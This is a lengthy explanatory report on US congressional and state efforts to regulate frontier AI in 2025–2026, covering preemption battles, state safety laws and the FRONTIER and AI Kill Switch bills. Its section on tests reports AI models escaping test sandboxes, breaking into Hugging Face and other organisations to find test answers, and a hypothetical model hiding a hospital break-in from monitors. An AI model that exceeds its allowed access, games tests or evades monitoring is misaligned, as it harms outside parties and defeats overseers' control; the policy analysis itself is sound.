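Shontel Brown, an Ohio Democrat, asked about work at the hearing. Her district had lost jobs to automation and offshoring, and she did not want AI to repeat the damage. She proposed more apprenticeships and AI courses at community colleges. Khanna mentioned tax changes that would reward companies for hiring people instead of buying robots. These ideas assume that people will still have jobs to train for. Beall told Khanna that he feared a future in which people were "not just unemployed, but they are unemployable." Retraining would do little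 about that. Clark recommended only that AI companies publish more data on how people use their systems at work.

Doubt about the danger is the hardest attitude to find in the public record, because members who think the subject is overblown have little reason to bring it up. Roe's survey could not distinguish doubters from members who had not thought about it. The best examples come from 2024, when Jay Obernolte and Lieu led the House's AI task force. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* quotes what both told Politico. Obernolte said more of his colleagues were questioning whether advanced models were really so dangerous, and called licensing "the wrong path." Lieu had signed the statement on extinction risk a year earlier, but said being scared was not enough for him to legislate and that he "would need to know what is the threat."

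By September 2026 Obernolte was promoting the FRONTIER Act and Lieu the AI Kill Switch Act, both bills on frontier models. Lieu at least answered his own question, since his bill deals with a particular threat, a system that its developer cannot shut down. Obernolte had objected to licenses but not to all rules, so his bill does not prove that he had become more afraid.

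## 2025 and 2026: the attempts to override state AI laws

Six days after House members discussed superintelligence in June 2025, the Senate held its main roll call on AI that year, over Republican leaders' effort to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. Congress had no safety rules of its own to replace those laws.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's budget reconciliation bill. It would have barred states from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, so it covered software that screens job applicants as well as frontier models. Laws that helped companies deploy AI could have stayed in force, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

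The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 to 214. Twelve days later Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, wrote on X that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had. She called the moratorium a violation of states' rights and said nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. The provision took up about two pages of a bill of more than 1,000, but Democrats on the committee had attacked it openly the week before the House vote. A no vote from Greene could have defeated the bill, though party leaders might have found another vote.

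In the Senate, the moratorium needed a budgetary effect to survive the Byrd Rule, so Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz made it a condition of receiving federal money. Under his first version, states that enforced AI laws would have lost access to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42 billion fund for extending internet service to places without it. After the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rule, asked for changes, Cruz limited the condition to $500 million in new broadband money. Democrats argued that his wording still put a state's share of the original fund at risk.

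Seventeen Republican governors asked congressional leaders to drop the provision. Marsha Blackburn also objected, partly because her state, Tennessee, had passed a law in 2024 against AI imitations of musicians' voices. On June 29 she and Cruz announced a compromise, a five-year moratorium that would exempt state laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of people's voices and likenesses. But the exempt laws still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and critics expected companies to use that phrase against almost any law.

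Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day. She said Congress should not block the states until it had passed federal protections such as the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law. She and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, then proposed an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting no.

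### What the 99 to 1 vote reveals

Cruz voted to remove his own provision, so the 99 votes include at least one from a senator who wanted the moratorium. After Blackburn left the deal, he probably lacked the votes to keep it. The 47 senators in the Democratic caucus needed only four Republicans to remove the provision, and Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had already objected in public. Republicans who supported the moratorium would have angered governors and child safety groups by voting to keep it, without saving it.

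The vote shows that a Senate majority would not accept this text. The true number of opponents was between 51 and 99, and the roll call cannot narrow that range. The House vote is no better as a measure of support, since it was on the whole budget bill and at least one member had not read the AI provision.

A senator could vote against the moratorium and still support preemption. Senator Marsha Blackburn later proposed a national AI law that would preempt state rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, according to a summary from her office. In return, developers would have to report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. The proposal is consistent with her objection in June 2025 to blocking the states before Congress had acted.

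The vote is even weaker evidence of fear of advanced AI. Most of the public argument was about children, musicians, consumers and the powers of states, so a senator who thought superintelligence was science fiction still had plenty of reasons to vote yes.

### The defense bill

Trump kept pursuing the idea. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, he told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money. On November 18 he called on Republicans to put a single federal standard into the annual defense bill or pass it separately, and complained of "overregulation by the States." The same day Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, told Punchbowl News that Republicans were considering it, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). By the next day, Republicans were circulating language that would preempt enforcement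 of state AI laws, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025).

Unlike the budget bill, the defense bill was not subject to the Byrd Rule. But it needed 60 votes in the Senate, including at least seven from Democrats, who had all just voted against a moratorium. Some Republicans also objected again. In early December Scalise said that leaders would look for another bill to carry the provision, and the final defense bill did not contain it. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) counts this as the second failure in Congress within six months.

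### Executive Order 14365

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which tried to do some of the same things without Congress. It directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for non-deployment funds from BEAD, the broadband program Cruz had tried to use in June. Those funds are the money left over after a state has paid for its broadband connections. The order also instructed White House officials to recommend a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws (The Daily Signal, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*).

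An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Only a federal statute, or an agency using power that Congress has given it, can preempt one. The task force therefore has to persuade judges that a state law is invalid, for example because it interferes with interstate commerce or contradicts an existing federal law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, raised this objection to the order within days. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how EPIC has opposed each of the administration's moves since.

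The administration can still pressure states without winning in court. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill on frontier models. The bill, sponsored by Republican Doug Fiefia, would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Fiefia then challenged a sitting state senator in the June primary and won with 69.5 percent of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The race was about more than AI, but opposing the White House on this subject evidently did not turn most Republican primary voters against him.

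Colorado also scaled back its AI law. The 2024 AI Act required companies to guard against discrimination when using AI in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Gov. Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. According to EPIC, it drops many of the safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Polis had criticized the original law when he signed it, and the legislature had already postponed it.

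### The framework and the FTC's proposal

On March 20, 2026, the White House published the legislative framework that the executive order had called for, asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." States would not be allowed to regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon." Nor could they penalize developers when other people used their models to break the law, or unduly burden lawful uses of AI. However, the White House asked Congress to leave states' general child protection laws alone, including as they apply to AI-generated abuse images, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. This exemption had been one of Blackburn's demands in 2025.

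The main House proposal later relied on the distinction between developing AI and using it. A reasonable argument for this distinction is that a company trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so one state's rules on training affect people in all the others, while its rules on how its own hospitals use the model do not.

The executive order had also asked the FTC to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI systems change truthful answers. On July 1 the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. Under the proposal, a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme." Under the established doctrine of implied preemption, judges set aside a state law when a person cannot obey both it and a federal law, or when it obstructs the federal law's purpose. But the FTC would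 apply the doctrine to a general consumer protection statute that long predates AI. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

In a policy statement, an agency explains how it reads the law, but judges do not have to agree. At the end of November the FTC's statement was still a proposal, and no court had endorsed its theory. The president had spent a year trying to override state AI laws, which Congress had refused to do, and all the state laws on frontier models were still in place.

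### What California, New York and Illinois require

Gov. Gavin Newsom signed the first of these laws, California's SB 53, on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed the stricter bill that eight of the state's House Democrats had opposed. New York's RAISE Act followed in December, and the Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in the spring of 2026.

All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and put most of their duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish, follow and update a safety framework explaining how it measures and reduces catastrophic risk and how it protects its model weights from theft. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and risks. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents. None of the laws requires a license or sets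 a level of danger at which a company has to stop.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Status | In force since January 1, 2026 | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Passed by the legislature; awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026 |

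An Illinois bill becomes law without the governor's signature if he does not veto it within 60 days of receiving it. Amendments moved the bill's effective deadline from 2027 to 2028.

The audits caused the most argument in Illinois. John Curran, the state Senate's Republican leader, said he saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbor from being an auditor, and the sponsors added rules on who qualifies. The Senate passed the bill by 52 to 5. Shaw Local, an Illinois news outlet, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic testified in favor of it. OpenAI wanted the states to copy one another to create a national standard without Congress. A coalition of startups complained that Illinois, by adding audits, had broken the understanding that the first three states would follow the same framework.

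### The House bill in three versions

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the first version on June 4, 2026, as part of their draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have set national rules for frontier models much like those of the three states. In exchange, states could not have created, kept or enforced any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. This preemption would have ended after three years. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office lists exceptions, including laws of general application, lawsuits under common law, and laws on the use or deployment of AI.

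*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. It said the draft would "preempt" a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI-generated images, audio and video. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft itself made no distinction between the two groups. Both would have stopped applying, though Congress would have replaced the frontier laws with something similar.

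Unions, consumer groups and AI safety groups objected to the draft within hours, while two software industry associations supported it. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Ted Lieu, Obernolte's former partner on the House task force, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

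The sponsors narrowed the clause when they introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. The introduced text barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office (2026) names the three frontier laws as the clause's targets and lists exceptions for rules that protect minors and rules on how states themselves buy and use AI. The California law on training data would probably have survived this version, since it does not concern catastrophic risk.

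Nat Purser, who had criticized the June draft, praised the narrower preemption in a statement collected by Capitol Releases. But the bill no longer included the three-year limit. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, also warned that the preemption would start at once, while the bill's system of private auditors would take years to build. During those years, a company could be free of Illinois's audits without yet facing federal ones.

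On November 19, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan published an outline of a third version. It would use floor preemption, which leaves stricter state laws in force. She has not released the full text.

### One strict state law under three designs

Suppose a state passes a law with four rules. Frontier developers must report every serious incident within 24 hours. They must pass an outside audit every three months. They must get a state permit before training a model above a certain size. Hospitals must tell patients when an AI system has read their scans.

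Under full preemption like the version the House passed in 2025, the state could not have enforced any of these four rules, because they all regulate AI models or systems. The ban on enforcement would have lasted ten years, or indefinitely if Congress had set no time limit. The 2025 text contained no federal rules, so developers would have had no duty to report incidents to anyone.

The June 2026 draft, by contrast, would leave the hospital rule in force because it concerns the use of AI. The draft would override the training permit, which regulates development. Its effect on the reporting and audit rules is less clear, because an incident can happen long after a company has finished developing a model. But the sponsors said the draft would displace similar rules in New York and Illinois, so it would probably override these too. Developers would instead have 15 days to report most incidents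 and would face audits every six months. After three years the state could enforce its rules again, though its legislature might need to pass them again first, because the draft would also bar states from keeping such laws on the books.

Under a federal floor, the 24-hour deadline and the three-month audits would stay in force as long as they were stricter than the federal rules. The permit would probably stay in force too, either because it is stricter or because it falls outside the areas the bill covers.

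| Rule in the imaginary law | Full preemption | Three-year preemption (June 2026) | Floor preemption (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report incidents within 24 hours | Falls | Probably falls for three years | Survives |
| Audit every three months | Falls | Probably falls for three years | Survives |
| Permit before training | Falls | Falls for three years | Probably survives |
| Hospitals tell patients about AI | Falls | Survives | Survives |

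The July version of the FRONTIER Act would permanently override the reporting and audit rules. The permit requirement might survive, even though it is the most demanding of the four rules, because it does not concern transparency, audits or reporting. A company could still argue in court that the requirement conflicts with the purpose of the federal law.

The other designs also leave room for legal disputes. For example, the Future of Privacy Forum says the June draft would not override a state law governing how companies offer chatbots to the public, but a court might decide that the law regulates development if obeying it means retraining the model. In a June 16 letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states predicted that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize" the clause in this way.

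A floor requires someone to decide which law is more protective. If the state's 24-hour deadline applied only to incidents in which a person was hurt, while the federal law gave companies 15 days but also covered near misses, the state law would be faster but the federal law would be broader. A court might reach different answers depending on whether it compared the laws rule by rule or as a whole. Penalties are also hard to rank, since the June draft allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation for each day, while California allows $1 million per violation with no clear daily limit. The Future of Privacy Forum concluded only that the federal penalties "may be less stringent."

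### The cost of differing rules

Technology companies argue that 50 sets of rules would be expensive and sometimes contradictory. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told a Washington panel on December 1 that some state online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He also warned that states could define AI products differently, and that small companies might pull out of states where the rules cost too much (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

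CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue. He assumed that without state laws, businesses would adopt AI faster and become more productive as a result, and that the government would collect tax on the growth. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the assumptions about adoption and productivity are CCIA's own.

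More than nine-tenths of the total therefore depends on how much state laws slow the adoption of AI, which nobody has measured well. If the true effect were a tenth of what Wagener assumed, the savings from taxes would shrink to roughly $56 billion. The estimate is also a poor guide to the effect of frontier safety laws, since requiring OpenAI to publish a safety framework is unlikely to stop a dentist from buying scheduling software. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but states enacted only 131 of them.

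Frontier developers do not yet face much of a patchwork. The three state laws use the same threshold and impose nearly the same duties, and a company that reported every incident within 72 hours, or faster in an emergency, would meet most of their deadlines. The largest developers can afford the paperwork. The argument that state laws burden small companies is stronger for rules such as California's training data law, which applies to companies of any size. Trahan's office cited this as a reason to preempt that law.

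The industry's better argument is about future state laws. Utah may pass a frontier law in 2027, other states could follow, and each could add its own requirements, as Illinois did with audits. If one large state required permits for training, it would in effect decide for the whole country whether a company could build a model, and people in other states would have had no vote. Preemption also gets harder with delay, as it has with privacy. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a group that favors light regulation, made this point in May, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

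### The states' answer

State lawmakers reply that they acted because Congress did not. Fiefia said on the December panel that states are "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments Congress can copy, and the Obernolte-Trahan draft did copy them. Fiefia objected to even a temporary freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (ChatGPT had been out for less than three years when the Senate voted on the moratorium).

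This argument is very strong against the 2025 moratorium and the executive order, which offered no federal safety rules in return. It is weaker against the FRONTIER Act, which would apply most of the states' requirements nationwide and go further on some points. Fiefia himself told the panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep control of matters like deepfakes, fraud and children's safety. His Utah bill dealt with catastrophic risk, so he seems to regard state frontier laws partly as stopgaps until Congress passes a federal law.

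The states' remaining argument is that Congress might preempt their laws and then never update the federal one, as it has left Section 230's main clauses almost untouched since 1996. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn today's floor into a federal ceiling. The sponsors' answer was the three-year limit, which would have made Congress return to the subject or lose the preemption. They dropped the limit in July, which strengthened Carson's objection.

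A president might also decline to enforce the federal law, as Trump did with the TikTok law in 2025. Obernolte and Trahan planned for this by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal rules in court. But the attorneys general could enforce only what Congress had written, even if those rules were weak.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption was so sweeping that the draft would do more harm than good as written. The November outline removes most of that problem, but also most of the reason for companies to support the bill. They would have to follow both the federal law and every stricter state law, so they would gain little of the uniformity they have asked for since 2025. Schruers said in December that preemption "for its own sake" was not the aim and that companies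 wanted a harmonized national approach. A federal floor would provide that only if states chose not to exceed it.

Butler thinks Congress could make AI rules nearly uniform without a broad ban on state AI laws. If Congress matched the strongest state protections, states would have less reason to add their own, and courts could settle direct conflicts through ordinary preemption. A bill that strong would need Republican votes in the Senate and probably Trump's signature. Preemption was also among the issues senators had to settle in the September 2026 Senate talks.

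## April to August 2026: security incidents and the first frontier safety bills

Before April 2026, members of Congress who feared frontier models could cite mostly forecasts and laboratory tests. On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company would offer it only to selected customers. Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to software makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In May, 35 House members wrote to the White House that more than 99 percent of these flaws were still unrepaired on the day of the announcement (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026).

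Members could understand this danger without a theory of superintelligence, because it threatened banks, companies and government agencies they already oversaw. Anthropic alone had decided to hold Mythos back. No federal law required it to, and none would have stopped a competitor from releasing an equally capable model. Later that month, unauthorized users reportedly gained access to Mythos through an outside vendor, which suggested that a company could try to restrict a model and fail.

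### The roundtable of April 16

Nine days after the announcement, a House Oversight subcommittee held the roundtable at which Eli Crane asked about "our own destruction." The Associated Press reported that many members openly worried about Mythos, but their concerns were quite different.

Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, doubted that Congress would act in time but hoped AI would cure diseases and help the economy. Dave Min, who feared a revolution, expected people in every district to feel AI's effects soon. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that an AI system might keep US forces from taking lethal action that it judged immoral. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, opened the meeting by praising the industry. He said one company's automated factories were the closest thing to *Star Trek* he had seen, and later asked how congressional districts could attract AI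 firms.

McGuire's concern is a kind of loss of control, since a commander cannot rely on a system that overrules orders. But a law to address it would make models more obedient to the military without reducing the dangers Frost and Min had in mind. The witnesses were also divided. Robert Atkinson, founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, told members he did not think AI was "going to kill us," but he wanted the government to fund serious AI safety research.

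### The letter of May 13

In May, Anthropic demonstrated Mythos to the House Homeland Security Committee behind closed doors, according to ThaiCERT's *U.S. Congress Accelerates Review of “Mythos” AI Model* (2026). The letter to the White House followed on May 13, addressed to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office coordinates federal cybersecurity policy. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, led the letter, and 19 Republicans and 16 Democrats signed it.

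The members made seven requests in the letter. Most concerned the flood of newly found software flaws: who would receive the reports, check them, decide which were most urgent, and help the operators of critical infrastructure install fixes. The members also wanted trusted defenders to get early access to powerful models under a voluntary arrangement. In the sixth request, they asked officials to watch for sudden jumps in models' abilities, including helping to make biological weapons and developing their own successors, and to plan for emergencies such as the theft of a model. Last, they asked which laws Congress needed to change.

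The letter proposed no mandatory requirements for AI companies, which made it easier to sign, but it committed 35 members to a detailed view of the problem. Four of the signatories, Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced two competing bills ten weeks later.

The members had written to Cairncross, but Lawfare doubted that he was driving the administration's response to Mythos. Axios' *Lawmakers press White House to act on AI cyber threats* (2026) reported that officials were divided over how aggressive new rules should be. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit models for cybersecurity tests up to 30 days before release. The tests were voluntary, but that month the administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. Americans for Responsible Innovation's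 *The path for federal frontier AI governance* called the result "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme." Sam Altman had asked Congress for a licensing system in 2023, but the White House was now deciding on releases without a statute or published standards.

Members of both parties complained about the secrecy. In a June 26 letter, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked about reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, had been ordered to stop publishing its findings (Office of Sen. Budd, 2026). In August, Mark Warner of Virginia and four other Democratic senators asked how the administration judged whether a model threatened national security (Office of Sen. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

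On July 15, Lieu said he could not think of one law with "any guardrails on AI" that House Republican leaders had passed that term, according to The Hill's *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI* (2026). This was literally wrong, because the House had passed the Take It Down Act, which covers AI-generated intimate images, in April 2025. But the House had not passed any safety rules for frontier models that term.

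### Models that got out of their tests

The next day Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced that an intruder had gotten into its systems and that it suspected the intruder was an AI agent. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. It had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. The models left the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI later acknowledged that the models had also gotten into four other services, according to MeriTalk.

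Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. On July 30, it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations, starting in April. A week later, Meta announced that one of its models had broken into another company's service during a test (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*).

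OpenAI's models had broken out of an environment built to contain them, while Anthropic and Meta blamed mistakes in how the tests were set up. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were connected. Its newest model stopped when it identified its target as real, but an older one carried on. The models seem to have been trying to pass their tests, and the incidents are weak evidence that AI systems have ambitions of their own. They are much stronger evidence that companies can lose track of what their models are doing, since OpenAI took days to notice the break-in and Anthropic took months.

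Members responded mostly with letters. On July 31 Andy Ogles (R-Tennessee) and Delia Ramirez (D-Illinois), who lead the House's cybersecurity subcommittee, asked OpenAI for a briefing. Their letter, published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), said that safeguards had failed to stop the attack but can also prevent defenders from using AI models to investigate attacks, which complicates writing rules.

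Greg Casar and 28 other House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions on August 10, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026). They asked the company to release its logs, describe every similar incident in the past year, and explain why it thought resuming training was safe. They also called for hearings and federal guardrails. OpenAI replied on August 31 but did not provide the logs, and Casar's office called the reply insufficient. In September, Richard Blumenthal also sent the company a letter, and Josh Hawley opened an investigation, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*.

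### What the FRONTIER Act would require

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, House members introduced two bipartisan bills on frontier models. The incident drew attention to both bills, but their sponsors had started work before it became public. The text of Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act is dated July 13, before Hugging Face had announced anything, and Obernolte and Trahan had published a draft of their bill in June.

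The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9925, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The bill bases a company's duties mainly on the company's size, although Saxena described it as scaling those duties to what the company's system can do.

Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model by the time it releases the model, including the results of any catastrophic risk assessments. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The definition only covers incidents to which a model contributes by helping someone make a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer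 or user.

A "large" developer is one that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $50 million. It would also have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, covering models it uses only internally as well as those it sells. An outside auditor would check each year whether the company was following its plan. The company would report to the government on the risks of internal use, normally every three months.

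The strictest rules apply to "very large" developers, which have spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion over three years. At least every six months, a licensed "independent verification organization" would judge whether such a company's precautions were good enough, which is harder than checking whether it had followed its own plan. The test is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose an auditor thinks a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $1 billion, so on a literal reading the model could pass if its expected benefits were worth $2 billion, even if those benefits went to people other than those at risk.

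A developer would have to report a "critical safety incident," such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control, within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. If the incident put people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Violations would cost up to $1 million a day. In return, developers would be exempt from state rules on the same subjects.

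A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the detailed rules, receive the reports and license the verifiers. This official could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so only Congress could extend the bill to dangerous models trained with fewer operations. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill has the same weakness.

The emergency power would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk." A first order could take effect without warning but would last no more than 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with new findings. The company could get a hearing and challenge the final order in court. Willfully violating an order could bring up to ten years in prison.

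The bill would also bar any federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on these grounds in any other way. This would rule out some of the informal restrictions of June, though an administration could still claim to be acting for a different reason.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9917, is much shorter. It would cover AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. The Department of Homeland Security, acting through the government's cybersecurity agency, would have 90 days to write the rules and would update its definitions every year.

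Companies would have to be able to stop a system from running, cut off its users, suspend individual accounts, and shut the system down completely. They would also have to report certain incidents within 15 days, including cases where a system resists being shut down, hides its abilities or actions from monitors, pursues a goal its developer did not intend, or unexpectedly causes ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.

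After such an incident, the secretary of homeland security could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company could go to court and ask the secretary to reconsider, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Defying the order could cost the company $20 million a day. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has a separate shutdown bill.

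Moran presented the bill as friendly to the industry. "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should," he said in Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it by the end of the year because advanced models were "already doing" unauthorized hacks, according to CNBC's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

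A kill switch is useful only if someone knows when to use it. OpenAI could presumably have stopped its own test at any time, but it did not know anything was wrong, and the bill would not require the kind of monitoring that might have revealed the problem. A company also cannot shut down copies of a model that other people have downloaded, so the switch would work much better for models that run only on their developers' computers.

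### One incident under both bills

Suppose a very large AI company sells a model to businesses. One weekend, while doing bookkeeping for a customer, the model breaks into a hospital group's payment system and hides this from the company's monitors. The company's staff find out at 9 a.m. on Monday. Nobody is hurt, but the hospitals spend $3 million on repairs.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would have to report a loss of control to the Commerce Department by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If the model had also disrupted equipment that keeps patients alive, the company would have to tell law enforcement by Tuesday morning. The under secretary could immediately demand a new outside assessment. But the commerce secretary could suspend the model only after finding an imminent risk of a catastrophe. The $3 million is far below the $1 billion in the definition, so the secretary would have to argue that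 the next break-in could be far worse.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company would have 15 days to report the break-in. If officials heard about it sooner, they could order a shutdown at once. They would not have to show that a catastrophe was near, because the model had already pursued a goal nobody gave it and hidden what it did. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, and tell customers about the order where practicable.

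If the same thing happened before the model's release, during a test of its hacking skills, the company's duty to report under the FRONTIER Act would hardly change. But the AI Kill Switch Act excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing." The company could argue that it had nothing to report, and officials could answer that a real hospital was never part of the test. All the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that summer began in tests, so it is unclear whether Lieu and Moran's bill would have covered the events they used to promote it.

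| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Incidents that begin in a test | Mostly covered | Unclear |
| Grounds for suspending a model | Imminent catastrophic risk | A listed incident has occurred |
| Length of a suspension | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | No fixed limit |
| Maximum fine for defying an order | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |

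### Warner's framework

Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had published a broader plan on July 21. His office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) describes a bill on frontier models and others on data centers, AI agents that act for consumers, AI-generated sexual images, and worker retraining.

The frontier bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model at least 21 days before releasing it. The agency would test the model and offer advice, but the developer could release it without following the advice. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) calls this "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime." A developer that refused access would be fined at least $100,000 a day, which is small for a company earning billions.

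Unlike the two House bills, Warner's defines a frontier model by what it can do, so a company could not escape the law by training a dangerous model cheaply. A board of experts would design the tests and keep them up to date. But the duty begins only shortly before release, so the NSA might not have seen OpenAI's unreleased model before it broke into Hugging Face while the company was still testing it.

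### Objections

Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's precautions to be adequate to the risk. That is mostly true even of the FRONTIER Act. A verifier could find a company's precautions inadequate and recommend changes, and the company would have to say how it planned to respond, but the bill sets no penalty for rejecting the recommendations. Commerce Department rules might require corrections in some cases, and the secretary could step in if a catastrophe was imminent. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, called frontier models "a four-alarm fire" and the bill imperfect and "only the first step" (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

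Safety advocates still supported parts of this legislation. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation backed the AI Kill Switch Act, saying in Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) that advanced models should never be deployed "without a reliable off switch." Other public interest groups went further in an open letter, Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), asking for an immediate congressional investigation and binding standards.

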